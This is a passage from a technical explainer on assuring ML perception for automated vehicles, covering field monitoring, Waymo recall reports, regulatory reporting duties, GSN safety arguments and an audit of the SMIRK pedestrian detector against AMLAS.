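Scenes from one drive resemble each other, so the software should shuffle whole drives rather than single scenes. A team that tests every week and investigates any result below 5% will have two or three false alarms a year.

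The test does not show whether the network now makes more errors. The team can estimate this by reweighting its old, labelled results to match the new mix of scenes. Suppose large vehicles cut in during 2% of the old scenes and 10% of the new ones, and the detector makes errors in 6% of scenes with such a cut-in and 1% of all others. The expected error rate then rises from 1.1% to 1.5%.

*Latent Two-Sample Testing* also uses a method called LIS to reweight results from one period to match later ones. For two later periods with known true values, the adjusted estimates were off by 0.96% and 0.50%. This is a strong result for gradual changes in traffic. But reweighting can't account for anything missing from the old data, such as the first electric scooters. It also assumes that the error rate within each kind of scene has stayed the same.

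Averaging scores over several images makes even a mediocre detector of unusual conditions useful. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tests a method that separates normal driving images from images taken in adverse conditions, without full labels for the latter. Its AUROC is 82.83%, which means the method gives a random adverse image a more unusual score than a random normal one about 83% of the time. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flags 5% of normal images would catch only 38% of adverse ones. But the average score of ten independent adverse images would exceed a threshold with the same false-alarm rate more than 99% of the time. If only one image in ten were adverse, the team would need about 650 images to detect the change with 95% probability.

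Worn cameras need a slightly different check. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) detects degradation by comparing images with undamaged reference images, although its tests use artificial damage. A fleet operator can also compare images from vehicles that drive the same streets. If only one vehicle's images drift, its camera is the likely cause.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that estimates of current accuracy based on the network's average confidence score tend to be too high under distribution shift. The overestimate is closely related to the gap between the mix of classes the detector reports and the true mix. The paper proposes comparing the outputs with a reference that does not depend on the detector's own labels.

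Labelling a small random sample later helps guard against failures of all these assumptions. Suppose a detector missed 2% of pedestrians before release, and each month labellers find 400 pedestrians from separate encounters by searching randomly chosen recordings. The team would expect about eight misses a month. If it investigates whenever there are 14 or more, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the miss rate doubles, it will have about a 73% chance of noticing in any given month. The labellers have to search whole images, not just the detector's own boxes.

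### From a field finding to the phase that failed

When monitoring turns up a dangerous event, the team can work through it in five steps:

1. **Record it.** Save the sensor data, the network's outputs, the vehicle's actions, any messages to remote staff, and the versions of the software and map.
2. **Reconstruct the chain of causes.** Work back from the hazardous behaviour to the output insufficiency, the triggering condition and the safety concern behind them.
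3. **Decide which phase failed.** If no requirement covers the situation, the fault is in specification. If a requirement covers it but the data do not, the fault is in data selection. If the data cover it and the network still fails, training is the likely source. Evaluation may also have failed, because it should have caught the error.
4. **Correct that phase,** and restrict where the vehicle drives if the correction will take time.
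5. **Repeat every later check,** including those that seem unrelated to the change.

Some findings from the field send developers back to the hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues mention a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer, where problems during deployment revealed hazardous conditions that nobody had identified at the design stage. In one of these, the system's classification was correct but it had marked too little of the tissue.

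*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2026) uses safety performance indicators to trigger this kind of investigation. In its example, an automated truck must not drive in heavy snowfall, and one indicator is how often the truck fails to detect it. If the rate exceeds its limit, engineers look for the cause. They may find that the limit rested on a wrong assumption and recalibrate it, or they may have to change the sensors or narrow the ODD. Changing the limit is much cheaper, so a careful team would ask for evidence that the limit was wrong beyond the fact that the truck exceeded it.

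Retraining also takes little effort, and it can hide a specification error. Suppose a detector misses many electric scooter riders. Its specification has no class for them, so the team labels 5,000 new images of riders as "pedestrian" and retrains the network. Recall for riders rises from 80% to 98%, and the indicator returns to normal. But the path-prediction software is still built for pedestrians who cover about three metres in two seconds, while a rider at 20 km/h covers 11. The tests can't reveal this because their labels follow the same specification, and retraining has removed most of the missed detections that drew attention to the problem.

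In other cases, retraining would correct little. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the robotaxi company Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down but not stop. The filing does not mention retraining, but better water detection would probably not have been enough, because the cars had already detected the water.

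### What an update can lose

A new version of a network can be better on average and still miss people whom the old version found. To measure this, testers compare the two versions person by person, as they do when engineers convert a network to 8-bit precision. If the new version finds 110 people the old one missed but misses 60 whom the old one found, recall rises despite the 60 regressions.

Testers then count gains and losses in each slice. Suppose the new version has three gains and 12 losses among wheelchair users. If gains and losses were equally likely, the probability of at least 12 losses in 15 changes would be 1.8%. But with 20 independent slices, there is about a 30% chance that at least one would look this bad by luck. The testers should therefore repeat the comparison on fresh images of wheelchair users.

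Some losses occur even if the data and settings stay the same, because networks trained with different random seeds fail on different images. A team can measure this by retraining the old version with several seeds and counting how many people each copy loses. If the copies typically lose 55, the 60 losses above are not unusual for a retraining. Each loss still matters to the person missed, so engineers should examine each one and judge how dangerous the miss would be.

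Earlier field failures belong in a permanent set of regression tests. Passing these tests is necessary but proves little about new situations, since developers have seen the images and may have trained on similar ones.

According to Paterson and colleagues, the checks in AMLAS's deployment stage apply to every later update as well as the first release. Even updating a software library requires evidence that the new version is compatible with the old one. The table is an interpretation of what different changes require.

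| Change | Earliest phase to reopen | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New class, requirement or ODD | Specification | The hazard analysis and everything based on it |
| New data or labels | Data selection | Coverage, label and leakage checks, then all tests |
| New weights | Training | All tests, the confidence threshold, calibration and monitor settings |
| New camera | Data selection | Relevance of the old images, then all tests and monitor settings |
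| New computer or software library | Evaluation | Timing and results on the vehicle's computer |
| New tracking or decision software | Specification | Requirements that assume how the software uses detections, then vehicle tests |

Monitor settings are easy to forget when a detector is retrained. If the new detector draws slightly looser boxes, SMIRK's anomaly detector has to reconstruct different pixels and may reject more people at the same error limit of 0.004.

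### The utility pole and the school buses

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
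- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.

Waymo updated its software to improve the response to poles and updated the map to add the missing edges. All 672 affected vehicles had both updates by 6 June.

The filing gives no cause, so the phase that failed must be inferred. The damage score presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. A low score for a solid pole suggests too few examples of poles within the road, which would be a data selection fault, or a weakness in training. If nobody had specified how to score such poles, the fault began in specification. An ordinary detection test might have missed the fault, because the system can detect a pole and still give it the wrong score. The missing map edge looks more like a data error, since Waymo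 described its work on the map as making it meet existing specifications.

The school-bus recall involved a regression introduced by a software update. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars would slow or stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but then drive on too early. The cars already had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The fault appeared only with the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the system sometimes inferred that the car was blocking the bus and should move.

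Field monitoring identified the first known event on 22 September, about a week after Waymo deployed the release broadly. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

The filing does not suggest that the cars failed to recognise the buses, so retraining a bus detector would not have addressed the fault. The specification probably lacked a firm rule that staying stopped takes priority over clearing the way, and the remedy adds one. Tests of the August release did not reveal the problem, and random driving might not have revealed it either. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October, it put the fleet's mileage at about two million miles a week. At that rate, the 12 citations over the roughly eight weeks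 in which the fault was widespread amount to about one per 1.3 million miles. Staged encounters with school buses would have been a much more efficient test.

Similar events continued after the November correction, but at least one had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus. The error was in the remote assistance, and perhaps also in a specification that let one mistaken answer override the car's camera data. The fact that a Waymo car had again passed a school bus was therefore not enough to show that the November correction had failed.

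In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the reported incidents came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but part of the period fell in the school holidays. To show with 95% confidence that citations had dropped to a tenth of the earlier rate, the fleet would need to drive about 40 million miles without a citation, or 20 weeks of term-time driving at the 2025 mileage.

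Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones followed a similar course. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed events in April and May 2026 to cars that did not recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It restricted freeway driving, then resumed it after updating the software in June. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that Waymo filed another recall in November over closed freeway lanes, with the remedy still in development, and that California barred its cars from freeways. The public accounts do not establish whether the June update failed or the later events had other causes.

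### Reporting duties in late 2026

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and to report serious ones within five days. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January.

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must also notify NHTSA within five working days, under Part 573 of the federal regulations. If it doesn't yet have a final remedy, it must add the details later. NHTSA requires eight consecutive quarterly reports on the progress of a recall. Waymo's own monitoring, police citations and reports from schools revealed the school-bus fault. The crash order alone would not have revealed it, since no crash occurred.

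In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers must monitor these vehicles in service and report safety-relevant occurrences to the approval authority, both periodically and promptly after any serious occurrence.

United Nations vehicle regulations apply in the countries that have adopted them, including the EU's members but not the United States. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor incidents after sale, correct the safety gaps they find and report critical incidents to the approval authority. Regulation 171, on systems that steer and brake while the driver remains responsible, also requires manufacturers to monitor the systems in use and report to the authority.

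## Assembling the safety argument

By the time a vehicle goes on sale, its developers have requirements, data sets, logs and test results from every phase, and they receive field reports afterwards. None of these shows on its own that the perception network is safe enough. A safety argument links them to that claim in steps that an assessor can check. Loba and colleagues point out that international regulation requires such an argument for the type approval of automated vehicles. They call the argument and its supporting documents together a "safety case", although many engineers use the two terms interchangeably.

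### How to read a GSN diagram

AMLAS and SMIRK both use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard diagram language for safety arguments. It has six main elements:

| Element | Shape | Purpose | Example for a stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim that is either true or false | The detector meets its safety requirements |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The way a goal divides into smaller goals | Argue separately about performance and robustness |
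| Solution | Circle | Evidence | The verification test report |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information that defines or limits a claim | The description of the ODD |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the argument relies on but does not prove | The hazard analysis found the right requirements |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a choice | Why a score of 0.90 is high enough |

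Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by" and lead from a goal down to its evidence, while arrows with hollow heads mean "in context of". A small diamond below a goal means that it has no support yet. Engineers also share patterns, which are reusable arguments with gaps in curly brackets for the details of a particular system.

A diagram helps readers find missing evidence, but not weak evidence. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) note that GSN offers little guidance on judging the quality of evidence, and that teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument pattern where it does not fit can be dangerous.

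### The six AMLAS modules

AMLAS provides an argument pattern for each of its six stages. The top goal is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. The context for this goal is the allocated requirements and the descriptions of the environment, the vehicle system and the component. The argument also assumes that the safety process for the whole vehicle identified those requirements correctly. The strategy then divides the argument into one part about development and another about deployment.

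| Stage | Main claim | Documents that support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Scoping | The component meets its allocated requirements in the stated environment | None directly; the other modules support it |
| 2 Requirements | The ML safety requirements are a valid translation of the allocated ones, and the network meets them | Requirements validation results |
| 3 Data | The data for development and verification are sufficient | Justification of the data requirements; data validation results |
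| 4 Learning | The development of the network is sufficient | Internal test results; model development log |
| 5 Verification | The network meets each ML safety requirement | Test and proof results; justification of the verification data |
| 6 Deployment | The allocated requirements still hold once the network is installed | Deployment validation report; integration test plan and results |

The main argument runs from the requirements module to the verification module. The data and learning modules attach to it at what GSN calls assurance claim points, and give reasons to trust the data and the network it refers to. If the labels turn out to be poor, the network may still meet its requirements, but the test results are no longer good evidence that it does.

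In the stop-sign example, an assessor can use this structure to find where the argument fails. The verification report might show a mean average precision of 0.92, above the required 0.90. This result supports the claim that the network meets its ML safety requirement, but it supports the top goal only if that requirement is a valid translation of SR1, which allows misses in at most 5% of frames. A detector can score 0.90 and still miss 10% of signs, so the argument fails in the requirements module even if the test evidence is sound.

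Two places in the patterns need particular care. In the learning module, one model development log supports three separate claims, about the type of network, its parameters and the development process, so an assessor has to find a reason for each in the same document. The deployment module includes a claim that a process will manage any violated assumptions throughout the vehicle's life, but the only evidence attached to it is the log of deployment assumptions. The log lists what to monitor, but because it is written before release, it cannot show that anyone is doing the monitoring or that the monitoring works.

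### One branch for SMIRK

Borg and colleagues filled in all six patterns for SMIRK, using the 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes. In the requirements module they divided the argument by hazard, with one goal for missed pedestrians and another for ghost braking. The table follows the missed-pedestrian hazard through the five phases. The last column is an audit based on the published evidence.

| Phase | Claim | Evidence | Audit |
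|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A component that meets its requirements recognises pedestrians in time to brake | Formal inspection; braking-distance calculation | The timing is well supported, but nobody derived the permitted miss rates from an acceptable risk |
| Data selection | The data are sufficient | Inspection of the data requirements; automated data checks | No pedestrian stands still throughout a run |
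| Training | The development approach is suitable, and the network passes on the internal test data | Development log; internal test results | The results pass with the monitor on, but come from a single training run |
| Evaluation | The network meets every requirement on independent data | Verification results; log of who did the testing | Separate engineers led the tests, but requirement 4 fails with the monitor on |
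| Monitoring | The requirements continue to hold in use | System tests; anomaly detector; log of erroneous behaviour | The anomaly detector rejects real people, and there are no field data |

The anomaly detector causes the most serious problem, and dividing the argument by hazard makes it hard to notice. In the ghost-braking branch, the detector is the evidence that SMIRK rejects objects unlike its training data. It should also appear in the missed-pedestrian branch as counter-evidence, because every real person it rejects is a new miss.

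The problem is worse in the deployment module, where one goal is that the system responds acceptably to erroneous inputs and outputs. When SMIRK wrongly rejects a person, meeting that goal depends entirely on an attentive driver, so the team should state that assumption in this branch of the argument instead of leaving it in the hazard workshop report.

An assessor would also find gaps between the documents. SMIRK's traceability matrix, which links ML safety requirements to data requirements, lists requirement 4 as unrelated to the data. That requirement concerns missing people in several consecutive images, and whether a detector does so depends heavily on which people the data contain. A useful data requirement would have called for sequences of people in many kinds of clothing. The list of documents at the end of the verification module includes the requirements, the verification data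 and the network but omits the test results, although the preceding text cites them as evidence.

### Requirement 4: 1% or 3%?

The text of requirement 4 allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-image sequences. The tables of results use a limit of 3%, and Borg and colleagues do not explain the difference. These are the sequences with two or more misses within 80 metres:

| Data | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
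|---|---|---|
| Internal test data | 216 of 101,564 (0.21%) | 239 of 101,564 (0.24%) |
| Verification data | 201 of 152,395 (0.13%) | 3,499 of 152,090 (2.3%) |

With the anomaly detector on, the component meets the limit in the table but not the one in the requirement. A limit of 1% would have allowed about 1,520 such sequences. The total number of sequences drops by 305 when the anomaly detector is on, although the images are the same. Counting all 305 as failures would raise the result only to 2.5%, so the discrepancy does not affect the verdict.

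An assessor should conclude that SMIRK does not meet requirement 4 as written, so the claim that it meets every requirement is unsupported. Without the anomaly detector, SMIRK meets requirement 4 but exceeds the limit on false positives in requirement 3, so neither version meets both requirements.

Besides the clerical error, the complete component's misses cluster, which requirement 4 should prevent. The component misses about 2% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses were independent and spread evenly over all pedestrians, about 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more, but the actual share is six times as high. The construction worker accounts for 92% of the added misses. If he accounts for the same share of the added sequences, about 6% of his sequences fail, twice what even the looser limit allows.

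The assessor should then find out where the 3% came from. The internal results don't help, because they would have passed at either limit, but the change history in the project's public repository may show when the figure first appeared. If the team chose 3% in a reviewed decision, the text of the requirement is out of date and the argument should include the reason for the choice. If someone raised the limit after seeing the result, the test could not have failed.

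A 3% limit is not necessarily unsafe, since nobody derived the 1% limit from an acceptable number of collisions, and SMIRK started braking in every system test with a pedestrian. To keep 3%, a team would have to show that the car still stops in time when misses cluster around one person. That will be difficult while SMIRK permanently ignores any object it has rejected once.

The team could instead correct the component. With the anomaly detector on, false positives could rise from 23 to 158 before requirement 3 failed, so a less strict threshold might satisfy both requirements. The team would have to choose that threshold on development data and test it on new verification data, because it has already studied the old verification data.

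Some smaller errors don't change any verdict. One table gives 2,972 misses within 50 metres, but another gives 2,927, which agrees with the other counts. With the anomaly detector on, recall for the whole verification set is 0.9654 in one table and 0.9616 in another. These look like copying errors. A script that reads each limit from the requirements file and writes the result tables would prevent them and the mismatch in requirement 4.

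### Three ways to organise the argument

AMLAS organises the argument by phase, which makes it easy to see which document is missing and who should supply it. But a single problem can be spread over several modules and look acceptable in each. For example, SMIRK's construction worker is one more figure in the data module, a small part of an average in the verification module and a correctly rejected anomaly in the deployment module.

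Chen and colleagues also start from phases in their safety argument for an end-to-end driving system from the British company Wayve. Their phases are requirements engineering, verification and validation, and post-deployment, which together contain 15 stages, such as test planning. For each stage they consider five factors: people, machines, methods, materials and environment. They then add a claim about how each factor was measured, which gives at least 150 small arguments. This is thorough, but a reader could easily lose track of a particular hazard among so many claims about the organisation.

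To organise the argument *by safety concern*, as in the German research project KI Absicherung, the team takes the known weaknesses of deep networks, such as brittleness and insufficient coverage, and argues that it has dealt with each one. This brings out weaknesses that a general argument about process might never mention. The construction worker would probably appear under insufficient coverage. But the structure doesn't show how much risk remains in total, and it can't cover concerns that nobody has listed. The mismatch in requirement 4, for example, belongs to none of the fourteen listed concerns. Borg and colleagues also cite Willers and colleagues' view that how to decide when an argument has covered a concern sufficiently is still an open question.

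A third option is to organise the argument *by requirement or by quantified risk*. According to Borg and colleagues, Schwalbe and colleagues (2020) broke down safety requirements to argue that the risk from functional insufficiencies is low enough, using pedestrian detection as an example. This structure would put the text of requirement 4 next to its test result, so a reader would be more likely to notice the two limits, but it can't reveal a missing requirement.

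Zhao and colleagues go further and build the argument around the probability that the network fails. To connect this probability to the phases, they divide a classifier's error into three parts:

total error = (error of this network − error of the best network of this design) + (error of the best network of this design − lowest possible error) + lowest possible error.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 3% of images, the best network with the same architecture would be wrong on 1%, and no classifier could do better than 0.4% because some labels are ambiguous. Training then accounts for 2 percentage points, the choice of architecture for 0.6 and the problem itself for 0.4. In practice, nobody knows the error of the best possible network. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that quantifying the link between most development activities and these errors is an open challenge. A precise figure in the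 top-level claim of such an argument can therefore depend on a good deal of judgement in the claims that support it.

The safety argument for a perception network is probably best organized around the requirements, because each has a result that can fail. The lifecycle phases then provide reasons to trust each result, and the list of safety concerns provides objections to it.

### Assumptions and counter-arguments

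Every safety argument has uncertain points and should show where they are. The simplest way to do this is to state assumptions, as AMLAS does with the requirements from the vehicle's safety process. Each assumption needs an owner and a way to detect when it stops being true, because otherwise stating it only hides the problem.

Assurance 2.0, a framework that the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby developed, also includes counter-arguments, or "defeaters", in the diagram. The team must either answer each one or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. The aim is a judgement so well tested that no credible new information would overturn it. For SMIRK's missed-pedestrian branch, three counter-arguments might be:

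- *The developers may have tuned the network to the verification data.* The team can largely answer this, because separate engineers led the tests and the data contain different pedestrian figures.
- *The anomaly detector may reject real people.* The results confirm this, so the team has to change the component or justify a different requirement.
- *The driver may not be watching the road.* No test of SMIRK can rule this out. The team has to accept the risk or add a system that monitors the driver.

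Assurance 2.0 also uses side claims to support individual steps of reasoning. For example, Chen and colleagues replace the claim that a vehicle is acceptably safe with the more concrete claim that it meets all its requirements. This step works only if the requirements are complete and correct, so they add a side claim that they are. That side claim may be the hardest in the argument to support for a vehicle on public roads.

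A confidence argument applies the same idea to evidence. It explains why a reader should believe a test result. In 2019, Burton and colleagues proposed such arguments for evidence about the performance of learned driving functions. For a recall of 99%, a confidence argument would cover whether the labels were right, whether the images resembled those from the vehicle's camera, and whether the developers had already seen them. Paterson and colleagues also suggest confidence arguments for the context documents, such as the description of the ODD, but leave them out of their diagrams for readability.

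### Why confidence figures cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose a team is 95% confident in its claim for each of the five phases. If the claims are independent, its confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the only thing that could make any claim false is a hidden mistake that would make all five false, such as a wrong definition of "pedestrian", the figure is 95%. If at most one claim can be false, it is 75%.

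Multiplication does work if each figure takes the earlier claims as given. For specification S, data D, training T, evaluation E and monitoring M,

The safety argument depends on five claims, one each for specification (S), data selection (D), training (T), evaluation (E) and monitoring (M). The probability that all five hold is the product of each claim's probability given that the earlier ones hold:

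P(all five) = P(S) · P(D | S) · P(T | S, D) · P(E | S, D, T) · P(M | S, D, T, E).

When a test engineer reports 95% confidence in a result, the figure alone doesn't show whether the engineer assumed that the labels were correct.

The error is more dangerous when two pieces of evidence support the same claim and a team multiplies their *doubts*. Suppose a test and a proof each leave a 10% doubt that a detector finds children. If the doubts were independent, the combined doubt would be 1%. But if both use the same labels, and the labels have a 5% chance of being wrong, the combined doubt is about 5.3%. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar problem for systems with a backup, where both channels are likely to fail on a hard case. SMIRK's three data sets all come from one simulator, so any doubt about the simulator's realism applies to the results from all three.

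Confidence in a claim is also different from a failure rate. Suppose a team is 95% confident that its detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians and knows nothing about the other 5%. In the worst case, the detector misses everyone if the claim is false. The probability that it misses the next pedestrian could then be as high as

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 5%.

Test results quickly rule out such extremes. After 1,000 independent encounters without a miss, the worst case consistent with the team's initial confidence drops to about 1 in 8,400. Zhao and colleagues recommend this conservative method, which shows why a statement of confidence needs supporting operating data.

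Even a correct probability for all five claims would not be the probability that the vehicle is safe. A car may brake for everyone it meets despite gaps in its data, or hit someone even though every claim is true, because the argument left out a hazard. Zhao and colleagues consider evaluating confidence a basic problem for every decision that relies on a safety case, whether the team uses numbers or ratings such as low, medium and high.

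### Objections to safety arguments

One objection is that a good process does not prove low risk. Chen and colleagues present three parts of the Wayve argument that illustrate this concern. To show that suitable people plan the tests, they cite the résumés of the test manager, project manager and quality lead, and reports confirming that these people are qualified. These documents could all be in order even if the car hits pedestrians.

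Process evidence should support test results, not replace them. A tester's qualifications, for example, are a reason to believe the test report. AMLAS requires results for each requirement, and Zhao and colleagues use process evidence only to establish initial confidence, which operating data must then confirm. The objection still holds against any branch of the argument that rests on process documents alone. Loba and colleagues similarly argue that collecting the documents a standard prescribes is no longer enough to justify releasing an automated vehicle.

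Another objection is that people who write a safety argument look for evidence that supports it. Loba and colleagues describe how this happens when a team collects evidence first and writes the argument at the end, so that the argument forms around whatever evidence is available. They link this bias to severe incidents in aviation. They recommend developing the argument and the system together, in three stages taken from earlier work by Kelly. A preliminary version follows the review of the requirements, when a gap in the argument can still be fixed by changing the design. An interim version follows the first design and validation work, and an operational version with complete evidence comes before the system is used.

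Starting early doesn't remove the incentive to reach a positive answer. Counter-arguments help, but Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias and the practical handling of counter-arguments among the remaining limitations of Assurance 2.0. The people who write counter-arguments often hope to answer them. An assessor from outside the project, with access to the raw results, is a stronger safeguard. Requirement 4 shows the value of that access, since anyone can find the mismatch by comparing two published passages.

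A third objection is that the published examples are small. SMIRK brakes for one pedestrian at a time in a simulator, and even that took 34 documents. Paterson and colleagues mention several other applications of AMLAS, including the prostate cancer system whose use revealed new hazards. Another is a wildfire alert system whose argument centres on two hazards, missed emergencies and false reports. A third recommends drug and fluid doses for patients with sepsis. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe. These examples show that teams in different fields can follow the method, but not that a reader could still check the argument for a city robotaxi with hundreds of hazards and frequent updates.

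Borg and colleagues expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to a real vehicle, but think data management and deployment would change the most. Those modules contain much of the evidence that a simulator makes easy to produce, such as exact labels and repeatable tests.

### Open questions and lessons from SMIRK

Paterson and colleagues list three open questions about their own method. The first is how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements. SMIRK's 93% accuracy limit, for example, began as an illustrative number and became a requirement. The second is how to justify the desired properties of data in terms of safety. Nobody can yet say, for example, how much a pedestrian detector's risk falls when its data become more balanced. The third is how monitoring can keep the requirements and the test evidence valid throughout a vehicle's life.

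AMLAS also covers only the learned component, so Paterson and colleagues advise combining it with guidance for the whole system, such as SOTIF. Borg and colleagues did this and found that the two fit together well. SOTIF covered the sensors, algorithms and brakes, while AMLAS specified the evidence for the learned component. They also found that they could build a prototype first and apply both methods afterwards without wasting the earlier work. This is compatible with Loba and colleagues' advice to start the argument early, as long as developers analyse the prototype's hazards before it becomes the product.

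The SMIRK team found it harder than expected to keep its evidence available. The data set takes up 185 gigabytes, far too much for the code repository, and no project partner volunteered to store it long term. AI Sweden, a non-profit organisation, eventually agreed to host it. A manufacturer would face the same problem on a much larger scale, and would have to keep its data because an assessor may need to rerun a test years after release.

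Liability also affected what the project could publish. The industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest legal responsibility, so the team removed most of the details of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their work. The omission is a particular problem for a safety argument because the claim of independent verification depends on knowing who did the testing. Loba and colleagues see liability as a reason to write a careful argument, since a manufacturer will need one to defend its decisions after an accident. Together, these reactions help explain why outsiders can audit SMIRK but hardly any commercial system.
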